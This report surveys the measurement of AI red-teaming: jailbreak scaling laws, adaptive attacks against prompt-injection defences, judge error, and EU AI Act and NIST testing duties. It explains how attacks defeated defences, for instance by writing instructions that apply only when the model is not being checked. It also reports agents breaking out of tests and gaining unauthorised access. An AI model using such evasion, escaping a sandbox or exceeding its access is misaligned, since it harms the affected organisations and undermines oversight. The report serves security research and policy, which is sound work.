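The most likely reason is that some goals are much harder to reach than others. If half the goals have a 2% chance per try and the other half are impossible, the average chance is 1%. After 100 tries, an attacker would have reached about 43% of the goals, compared with 63% if every goal had a 1% chance. More tries would help only with the first half.

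Attackers who learn from their failures can do better than the formula predicts. In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an attacking model that saw each result and revised its next attempt succeeded more often than one that used the same number of queries on separate attempts.

Testers can also repeat one attempt without realising it. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their attacks had sent the same text 100 times to a model set to give nearly the same answer each time. They reran the experiment after making the model's answers more random. They recommend counting the distinct responses to each request, since a very low count may reveal the problem.

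### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured how repetition affected the leading models of the time. For each of 159 harmful requests, a program tried random variations, such as scrambled letters or changed capitals, until the model gave a harmful answer or the program reached 10,000 tries.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the unaltered requests when each was sent once. By sending altered versions, the program got it to comply with 41% of requests within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. The program's success rate against GPT-4o reached 89%. A prompt that had worked once worked only about 20% of the time when the researchers sent it again, so chance accounted for much of the success.

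The success rate per goal, *S*, roughly followed a power law in the number of tries, *N*:

−log *S* = *aN*⁻ᵇ

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model. Each tenfold increase in tries multiplies −log *S* by the same factor. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates at 100 and 10,000 tries imply a factor of about 0.53, so the rate at 1,000 tries would be about 62%. Hughes and colleagues used results from 1,000 tries to predict the rates at up to 10,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points across text, images and sound.

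Differences between goals can produce this pattern. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that each goal has its own chance of success per try and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. When the number of tries, *N*, is large, the share of goals the attacker has not reached shrinks in proportion to *N*⁻ᵅ, where α depends on how many goals are nearly impossible. If 60% remain after 100 tries and α is 0.3, about 30% remain after 1,000.

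Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the attack success rate after 1,000 tries. Their predictions were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that which attack works better can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random alterations did worse than another attack on the first try but better by the fifteenth.

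*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that these success rates follow a clean power law. It attributes an apparent change in the pattern at very large numbers of tries to limited dataset size. Forecasts for far more tries than testers have made therefore need caution. Feng and colleagues also warn that their fitted values may change with a different set of requests.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

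A fixed list of attacks gives a defence an advantage, because its developers may have seen similar attacks while building it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods chosen and adjusted for each. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero.

The researchers used an attack loop that proposes texts, scores the results and revises the most promising texts. In some versions they trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and in others a language model rewrote the texts. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

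| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adapted automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
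| A check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% and 95% |

Older, fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The Data Sentinel figure measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's.

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to remind the model of its task. The successful attacks presented the malicious task as a step that the user's request required, so the reminder didn't help. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request to summarise the tool results, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. An attacker who knew this wrote instructions that applied only when the model was not summarising, which raised the attack success rate from 76% to 95%.

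These attackers had large computing budgets, and those attacking the detectors could see a confidence score after each try. Many criminals would have neither advantage, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can still block unsophisticated attacks. But the earlier tests could not show that the defences would stop a determined attacker.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test of nine defence set-ups against an attacker that changed its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that didn't fail used ordinary code to check each response before the user saw it, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent, the upper limit on the leak rate would be about 0.02%. That limit wouldn't apply to an attacker who disguised a secret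 in a way the code didn't recognise, much as the EchoLeak attack used an unusual link format.

### Tests of current models with stronger attackers

By late 2026, the best models resisted most known prompt injections. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the attacks reused from Gray Swan's competition worked against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Google DeepMind researchers wanted to know whether better attackers could still succeed.

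The test used 100 scenarios in which the attacker tries to make an agent use an unrelated tool. In one, a user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker plants text meant to make it record health readings as well. Sixteen attacking agents worked in teams of two, shared notes and looked up the best attempts so far. Together they had up to 320 tries per scenario. The table shows the share of scenarios in which they succeeded.

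| Model under attack | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon withstood all 15,000 tries across 100 scenarios when Gemini 3.7 Flash was the attacker. If the tries were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.02% per try. But a stronger attacker succeeded in 13 of the same scenarios with the same number of tries. The statistical limit accounts only for chance variation in one attacker's results, so it doesn't apply to a better attacker.

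The agents also learned from one scenario to the next. Starting without any known strategies, Argon succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65% of scenarios. When it could save and reuse successful strategies, it succeeded in 95%. Tests that start fresh for each goal may therefore underestimate an attacker who works on the same model for weeks.

These figures probably overstate the danger to users. The actions were mostly harmless, and a model that follows a harmless planted instruction may refuse a harmful one. Google also switched off Gemini's external defences for the main test. In a smaller test with those defences on, agents running on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, got Gemini 3.6 Flash to carry out malicious instructions in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries.

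An automated attacker can fail because of how its developers trained it. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) explains that an attacker that never succeeds against a strong model gets no signal about how to improve. When the researchers instead trained one against a series of increasingly resistant models, it learned to break leading models. *AutoPI* (2026) points out that a test can also overstate a model's resistance by leaving out a technique, however well the attacker adapts the ones it uses.

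### People and automated attackers

Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 Crucible users made on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. They used rules, a trained classifier and language models to identify automated sessions. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, while those who worked only by hand solved 47.6%.

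Automation had an advantage partly because it made more attempts, averaging 472.5 per session compared with 8 in manual sessions. In one case, a program's requests for a protected database table failed 613 times before the next one worked, and few people would have kept trying that long.

People often found a solution faster by hand than with automation, with median times to success of 1.5 and 11.6 minutes. One person got a secret on the twelfth try by framing the request as a guessing game. People working by hand also had a higher success rate on five of the 30 challenges, though too few users automated those five for a reliable comparison.

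Users chose their own methods, so the study can't show how much automation itself helped. Someone who solves an easy challenge in two minutes has no reason to write a program, and those who do write one may be more skilled or more persistent. The "automated" group also includes people who combined manual and automated methods, and they may have found an approach that worked by hand, then used a program to try variations of it.

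In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found a clearer advantage for people. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every case. The hundreds of participants could try a wide variety of ideas, so this doesn't show that one tester would beat the program.

Wallace and colleagues have since tested OpenAI's GPT-Red on a similar task, using scenarios from Gray Swan's late-2025 competition with GPT-5.1 as the target. It found more successful attacks than the human participants had. They caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. GPT-Red can also attack a working product. After practising in a simulation, it posed as an administrator and got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut a price to 50 cents.

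A company can reasonably use people to look for new kinds of weakness and automated tools to test many variations of each one. If it relied only on people, it would now miss attacks that criminals can find with similar tools.

### How judges make mistakes

A person or a program has to decide whether each attack succeeded. This is easy when the goal is a particular action. Kurakin and colleagues, for example, used a program to check whether the agent had called the right tool with the right details. It is harder to decide whether an answer gives useful help with a crime.

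A judge can miss successful attacks or count failed ones as successes, and both errors affect the measured success rate. If the true rate is *r*, and the judge counts a share *t* of real successes and a share *f* of failures as successes, the expected measured rate is *tr* + *f*(1 − *r*). For example, if *r* is 1%, *t* is 90% and *f* is 2%, the expected measured rate is about 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate.

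The more answers a judge scores, the more likely it is to mistake a harmless one for a successful attack. If that judge's errors were independent, it would have about an 87% chance of making this mistake at least once in 100 harmless answers. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every apparent jailbreak by hand.

A judge's errors can also bias a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models with a true success rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge makes different kinds of error on the two models, so their expected scores are 46% and 60%. Testers should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each model.

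Judges can disagree by more than the differences testers want to measure. Zhang and colleagues compared two judges, a language model and a classifier designed to detect harmful text. On requests disguised as computer code, their results differed by up to 40 percentage points, and neither was consistently higher. The classifier sometimes reacted to harmful words that the tested model had only repeated from the request.

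Judges who agree that an answer is harmful may still disagree about whether it is harmful enough to count as a successful attack. In one of Zhang's tests, an attack succeeded on 67 of 100 requests by the usual standard, but only 24 of the answers gave specific, usable help. A company worried about its reputation may care about the first number, while one worried about practical misuse may care more about the second.

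The test requests may be poor measures of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of supposedly forbidden requests, which included a question about using adult dating apps. They found that complying with only one of the set's ten political requests would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A model that answered the other nine helpfully would look unsafe even though its answers didn't clearly break the policy.

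### The "security theater" criticism

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed industry examples and research and concluded that basic questions about the meaning and role of AI red-teaming remained open. They see value in the practice, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on security theater, which means measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them.

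A company can truthfully announce that it red-teamed a product without saying what the testers attacked, how many tries they had or which safeguards were on. Customers can't tell from that whether experts tested the product for a month or somebody spent an afternoon running a list of old prompts. The announcement also doesn't show that anyone fixed the weaknesses the testers found.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current efforts focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models and neglect established cybersecurity practices. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current red-teaming works.

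Feffer and colleagues propose a bank of questions to guide future exercises. Together with the measurement problems above, this suggests that a useful report would include:

- the goals, the number of tries at each, and the success rate both per attempt and per goal
- what the attackers knew, what feedback they received, and whether they adapted their methods
- the exact model version, settings, tools and safeguards
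- how the testers judged success, and how often the judge was wrong
- which weaknesses the company repaired, and the results of a new test with fresh attacks

Such reporting largely answers the complaints about vague scope and hidden methods. Anthropic's detailed figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat describes, show a difference between settings that a single average would have hidden. In a restricted coding environment, attackers failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer screen, they succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

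Developers have reported results inconsistently. When VentureBeat compared safety documents from four developers in 2026, only Anthropic's showed how the success rate of injection attacks rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave a single score on known attacks. Reporting is improving, as OpenAI has since published the success rate within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra.

Retesting can show whether a repair worked. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's new attempts succeeded in scenarios outside the training data. Outsiders still need to test the model because it had trained against the same attacker. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan has organised a three-week public bounty, sponsored by several AI developers, for attacks on complete agent products.

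The charge of security theater is therefore fair against a bare announcement, but much weaker against a detailed report with a retest. Even an honest, detailed report can miss an attack that nobody thought to try, and a company can choose which tests to publish. The test format can also change how models rank. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), by researchers at the technology company Cisco, found that leading models ranked differently when tested with single messages than with longer conversations. A company could look safer by publishing only the more favorable ranking, without falsifying anything.

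### How long a result stays valid

A test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test, and even a small version update can change the result a great deal. Gemini 4 Argon, acting as the attacker, succeeded within 150 tries in 97% of scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash but in only 69% against Gemini 3.7 Flash. That update made the model safer, but a customer can't assume the next one will.

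A result can also become outdated without any change to the product. Gemini 3.7 Flash failed in 18% of scenarios when the attacker was another copy of itself and in 69% when the attacker was Argon. A company that tested its assistant before Argon existed would need to test it again to learn how it performs against attackers that strong.

Sets of attacks also become outdated. Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from Gray Swan's late-2025 competition against GPT-5.6, and none worked. The judge counted one success, but a person found this was an error. On Gray Swan's newer benchmark, attackers had a 27.0% chance of success against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts. The extra attempts explain some of the difference, but a perfect score on old attacks didn't mean the model would resist newer ones.

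Gray Swan gives developers the successful attacks on their own models, which helps them fix the models but makes those attacks less useful for later tests. Dziemian and colleagues therefore plan new scenarios for each of Gray Swan's regular competitions. In the late-2025 round, the number of successful attacks on each model rose almost linearly with the number of attempts, and participants were still finding them at roughly the same rate when the competition ended.

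## What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name, has to decide what level is appropriate and show that the system reaches it. European law sets no minimum number of attacks for testers to try and no maximum success rate for those attacks. No provider has to comply yet, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

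### The first four paragraphs

The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the official wording in five paragraphs. Under paragraph 1, which contains the general requirement, the system must also perform consistently throughout its life. A provider therefore can't rely on a single test before launch if the model or its documents change later.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission, the EU's executive, to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and other aspects of performance.

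Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, but not its cybersecurity, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, and any foreseeable circumstances that could lower it.

Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults, which can occur without an attacker. The provider can deal with these through backups and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become input for later operations. Paragraph 4 would cover a gateway that runs out of memory while retrying requests, as one customer's LiteLLM gateway did in September 2026.

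### What paragraph 5 covers

Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities.

It is unclear who counts as unauthorised. A registered user who jailbreaks a system has permission to use it, but not to change how it behaves. Recital 76, one of the introductory passages that help courts interpret the Act, refers instead to "malicious third parties". That description fits a paying customer who attacks the system, but a recital can't override the article.

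The defences must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". A successful attack therefore doesn't prove that the provider broke the law, and a provider whose defences are inadequate breaks it even if no attack succeeds. Paragraph 5 then lists weaknesses and attacks specific to AI. The examples in the table don't come from the Act.

| Named in paragraph 5 | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
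| Data poisoning | Someone manipulates the training data | A customer submits misleading examples that the provider later uses for training |
| Model poisoning | Someone manipulates a ready-made component used in training | A downloaded model contains a hidden backdoor |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | An input makes the model err | A job applicant hides an instruction in a CV |
| Confidentiality attacks | An attacker extracts protected information | A chatbot repeats a memorised phone number |
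| Model flaws | The model has a weakness of its own | It refuses a typed request but obeys the same words in an image |

The provider needs measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks, so a filter without monitoring or a response plan may not be enough. But they are required only "where appropriate", so a provider that never trains on customers' data, for example, has less to do about data poisoning.

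The law firm Lewis Silkin complained in 2024 that the Act does little to explain these attacks or what an appropriate defence would be. It suggested that companies consult NIST's work on adversarial machine learning and test their systems regularly. Article 15 itself doesn't mention penetration tests, red teams or any other kind of test.

### Where the duty to test comes from

The duty to test comes mainly from Article 9, on risk management. For example, the Act treats a program for scoring CVs as high-risk. Before a company puts such a program on the market, it must test whether the program meets the requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15. The company must choose its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing.

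The Act doesn't prescribe a threshold, so the company could set its own, such as allowing hidden instructions to change the score of no more than one CV in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that its system meets this limit, it would need about 3,000 independent attack attempts, all of which fail.

Annex IV requires the company's technical documentation to describe its cybersecurity measures and testing procedures, and to include test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. A company that never tested the program against attacks would have little evidence to show a regulator that the program was resilient.

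Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. For most of the uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, the provider carries out this check itself. The recruitment company may therefore sell its program without any outsider having looked at the test results. Providers of biometric systems need a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, unless they apply harmonised standards (official European standards that support a law). The notified body can ask for more tests or carry out its own.

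Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether these rules require penetration tests. The argument that they do is that paragraph 5 concerns deliberate attempts to exploit vulnerabilities, and a company can hardly test its resilience to such attempts without making some itself. The argument against is that EU lawmakers require such tests explicitly when they want them. Article 55 of the same Act requires "adversarial testing" of certain models, and the EU's law on digital resilience in finance requires some firms to undergo penetration tests modelled on real attackers.

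Article 15 is probably best read as requiring providers to test against attacks but letting them choose how. A company whose program reads CVs from strangers would struggle to justify a test plan that didn't include CVs with planted instructions. It could more easily justify using its own staff instead of an outside red team, or testing a copy of the system.

### The draft cybersecurity standard

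The EU's standards bodies are developing a harmonised standard, *prEN 18282* (2026), to turn paragraph 5 into detailed requirements. If the Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators will assume that a provider that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they have evidence otherwise. This is called a presumption of conformity. Providers may also comply in other ways.

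The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and the German standards body DIN set a deadline of July 15. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European bodies responsible, had already agreed to shorten the procedure for AI standards. If the comment stage goes well, they will skip the usual formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. This gets a standard to companies sooner, but the first version may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

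The draft is much more specific than Article 15. It has a chapter on testing, with sections on resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality and "composite and red-team testing". Other sections cover the events that should trigger a test, what the attacker is assumed to know and the criteria for passing.

The draft also allows for the limits of current defences and accepts that nobody can eliminate every risk. A provider that can't reasonably use a particular technique may choose another and justify the choice in its documentation.

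This draft standard excludes conventional cybersecurity, leaving the security of servers, networks and ordinary software to other standards. Many of the year's most damaging attacks on AI services, including both LiteLLM compromises, exploited those parts. A company that followed only this standard could therefore still leave attackers an easy way in.

### Whom Article 15 binds

A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education or law enforcement. Or it may be a product, such as a medical device, that is covered by the safety laws in Annex I and needs an independent assessment, or a safety component of such a product.

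A shop's customer-service assistant and a general chatbot's endpoint normally fit neither description. Article 15 therefore probably does not cover most of the services attacked in the cases described so far, even when an attack could do serious harm.

The range of systems that count as high-risk may change. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list a system's intended purpose among the general principles for classification. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the draft's examples suggest that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk rules broadly, and the firm highlights general-purpose systems whose providers haven't clearly excluded high-risk uses. Gowling WLG, another law firm, says the provider must describe the purpose consistently across all its materials. A company that bans recruitment in its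 chatbot's terms but advertises the chatbot to recruiters could therefore be unable to rely on the ban to avoid the high-risk rules. The guidelines aren't binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) expects the final version by the end of 2026.

Article 55 sets separate duties for the makers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These companies must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack, and evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission's list of systemic risks includes loss of control and "cyber offense".

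Article 55 and Article 15 call for different tests. Under Article 55, a model maker might test whether its model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power station. The results wouldn't show whether a CV-screening program built on that model ignores instructions hidden in a CV.

### Building a high-risk system on a hosted model

If the recruitment company connects its program to a hosted model, it becomes the provider of the high-risk system and has to meet Article 15. The model maker is a supplier, and the two must have a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the recruitment company needs to comply with the Act.

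A company can also become a provider by changing the purpose of a finished product. If it offers another company's general chatbot as a tool for choosing job candidates, Article 25 makes it the provider of the resulting high-risk system. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, specifies that the chatbot's original provider must share technical documentation with the new provider, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and provide targeted access for testing and validation.

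The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system, and a chatbot company has an obvious incentive to do so. A customer that ignores this still has all the duties of a provider, but less evidence to show that it meets them.

The rule on written agreements with suppliers doesn't include the exception. A model maker that sells access for use in a high-risk system therefore seems unable to avoid that rule by adding a line to its terms, though it could refuse such customers. The amending law also lets regulators fine companies that neglect either duty.

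The agreement should also specify which tests the recruitment company may run on the model maker's systems, and require the model maker to give notice before changing the model so that the company can repeat its tests.

### Four attacks tested against the wording

The recruitment program shows how Article 15 might apply to four attacks on a hosted service. No court has interpreted paragraph 5, so the analysis of each attack is an argument about what the text means.

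In the first case, a thief finds the company's API key in public code and resells access to the model. The thief is unauthorised, but may not have altered the high-risk system. The company could say that the thief used someone else's model while the CV program kept producing the same scores. A regulator could answer that the theft affected the program's performance if it used up the quota and left the program unable to score CVs. Theft that only runs up a bill is probably outside paragraph 5. Paragraph 1 still requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, and under Recital 76 providers should consider the underlying computer infrastructure where appropriate. A company that leaves its keys in public code would have trouble arguing that its security was appropriate.

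Paragraph 5 applies most clearly to an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV. The applicant is allowed to submit a CV but not to set the score, and the attack changes the output. The company might object that the model made no "mistake", since it followed an instruction as its developers had trained it to do. It could also argue that a full sentence of instructions hardly fits the draft standard's definition of an adversarial example as an input with a small alteration.

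Neither objection is strong. The program is meant to assess applicants, so a score dictated by an applicant is a mistake whatever the reason. The draft standard also defines indirect prompt injection as an attack in its own right. The company's better argument is that no known defence stops every injection, so a single successful attack doesn't show that its measures were inappropriate. That argument would be more convincing if the company had tested the program against realistic attacks and had a person review unusual scores.

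Distillation is harder to fit into the text. Suppose a rival opens hundreds of accounts, submits 500,000 invented CVs and trains its own program on the scores. This doesn't alter the system, and paragraph 5 begins with attempts to alter one. But the paragraph also lists confidentiality attacks, which usually leave the system unchanged, so it can't require alteration in every case. The draft standard counts model extraction as a confidentiality attack and includes attacks that reveal "proprietary system behaviour".

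Under that definition, a distillation campaign would probably count. The provider might still need only modest defences, because the Act mainly protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and distillation mostly harms the provider's business. The case for strong defences is better when an attacker tries to recover personal details from the CVs used in training.

The campaigns against Claude raise a question under Article 55, which applies to Claude as a general-purpose model. The Act's recitals list "model theft" among the dangers that the maker of such a model should consider. Anthropic could argue that theft includes copying a model's abilities through its answers. A narrower reading would limit theft to taking the model's parameters, which never left Anthropic's computers.

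In the last case, an intruder takes over the gateway between the program and the model. By changing requests or answers, the intruder could raise one applicant's score and lower another's. This meets every condition in the first sentence of paragraph 5. That sentence applies even if the gateway is ordinary software and the attacks listed in the paragraph are all specific to AI, because the list adds to the general requirement. Recital 76 also expressly mentions attacks through the underlying infrastructure.

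Responsibility could depend on who runs the gateway. If the recruitment company supplies it as part of the service, the company has to secure it. If an employer sends the program's traffic through its own gateway, the employer is a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system in its work. Deployers have to follow the provider's instructions, so the recruitment company's instructions should explain how to connect the program safely. Following the draft standard wouldn't settle the matter in the company's favour, because the standard doesn't cover conventional security.

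### Dates, fines and the Cyber Resilience Act

The high-risk rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Article 55, for general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce Article 55 |
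| December 2, 2027 | Article 15, for the uses listed in Annex III |
| December 11, 2027 | Most of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| August 2, 2028 | Article 15, for products under Annex I |

Systems already on the market on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the recruitment company sold its program to one customer in November 2027, it could keep selling the same version to others without meeting Article 15. This gives companies a reason to launch early. The exemption may not last long for a hosted service, since replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change. Providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

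The amending law moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. The Commission can also limit how far Article 15 applies to other products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well.

A provider that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A large company with a turnover of €2 billion could owe up to €60 million, and a small one with a turnover of €10 million could owe up to €300,000. The same percentage and €15 million figure apply to makers of general-purpose models.

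National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems. The Commission's AI Office will usually supervise a system if the company or group of companies that makes it also makes the general-purpose model behind it. To make such a company obey an order, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is about €274,000 a day.

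The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software products that connect to other devices or networks. It covers a hosted service mainly when a product depends on that service to work. Manufacturers must test and review their products' security regularly, so a provider may have a clearer duty to test under this law than under Article 15.

Under a rule that now appears in both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This saves a company from proving the same thing twice, but a system vulnerable to prompt injection could pass if assessors only check for outdated software. According to the amending law's recitals, the rule applies only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the requirements of Article 15, which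 limits that risk. The company must still prove the system's accuracy and robustness separately.

### The Commission's inquiries into AI companies

On July 31, 2026, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about recent hacking incidents, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and an Anthropic model had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The officials spoke two days before the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

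In August, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia for information about safety, security and how they train their models. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) describes this as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

In the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

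Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the main legal question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". The agents did act on real systems, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition.

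The Commission has suggested another reason the exemption might not apply. It told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. The Act's recitals partly support this, because they exempt a company's purely internal use of its own model only if the use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that the exemption was written for work like evaluating an unreleased model.

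The Commission may have a stronger argument under Article 55, which requires model makers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. The companies could still answer that this duty begins only when the model goes on the market.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach doesn't give companies enough legal certainty. He thinks the EU should change the law if the exemption does cover escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, argues that the current Act can't leave "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent gets out. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers, even those working outside the EU, have to follow the same rules as large AI companies if their work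 isn't exempt.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, doubts that the AI Office could do much even if the Act applies. He told MLex that it can't keep a model off the European market, which understates its powers, since Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. He is more convincing on the practical problem that a model may remain available online whatever the Commission decides.

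*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies.

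## What NIST control CA-8 requires

CA-8, a security control for US government computer systems, requires an organisation to conduct penetration tests, which Article 15 never mentions. The control is a single sentence with two blanks, where the organisation fills in how often it will test and which systems or components it will test.

CA-8 belongs to Special Publication (SP) 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. A control is a safeguard or procedure, such as limiting each user's permissions or keeping an inventory of equipment. Many controls have numbered enhancements, which an organisation can add to the basic requirement.

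NIST published the current revision of the catalogue in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. The control was already in the previous revision, and Open Security Architecture's *CA-08 Penetration Testing*, which compares the control with other standards and laws, lists no significant changes between the two.

### The control, its discussion and its enhancements

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* explains, in a discussion after the control's text, that a penetration test goes beyond automated scanning and needs people with demonstrable skills in network, operating system or application security. NIST considers such tests especially important when an organisation moves from older to newer technology. Its example is a change in the internet's addressing system, but adding a language model to a government website fits at least as well.

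The discussion describes a standard three-stage method. The testers analyse the system with full knowledge of how it works, identify possible vulnerabilities from that analysis, and then test whether an attacker could exploit them. Everyone involved agrees on the rules of engagement before testing begins. NIST wants these rules to reflect the tools and techniques that real adversaries would probably use. It also warns that testers may see information protected by law, so the rules or a contract should explain how to handle it.

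CA-8 has three enhancements. The last column of the table comes from NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), which sorts the controls into ready-made sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

| Control | What the organisation does | What it decides for itself | Security baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA-8 | Conducts penetration tests | How often, and on which systems or components | High only |
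| CA-8(1) | Uses an independent tester or team | Whom to use | High only |
| CA-8(2) | Runs red-team exercises | Which exercises | None |
| CA-8(3) | Tries to get past the physical access controls at a facility | How often, and whether to announce the attempts | None |

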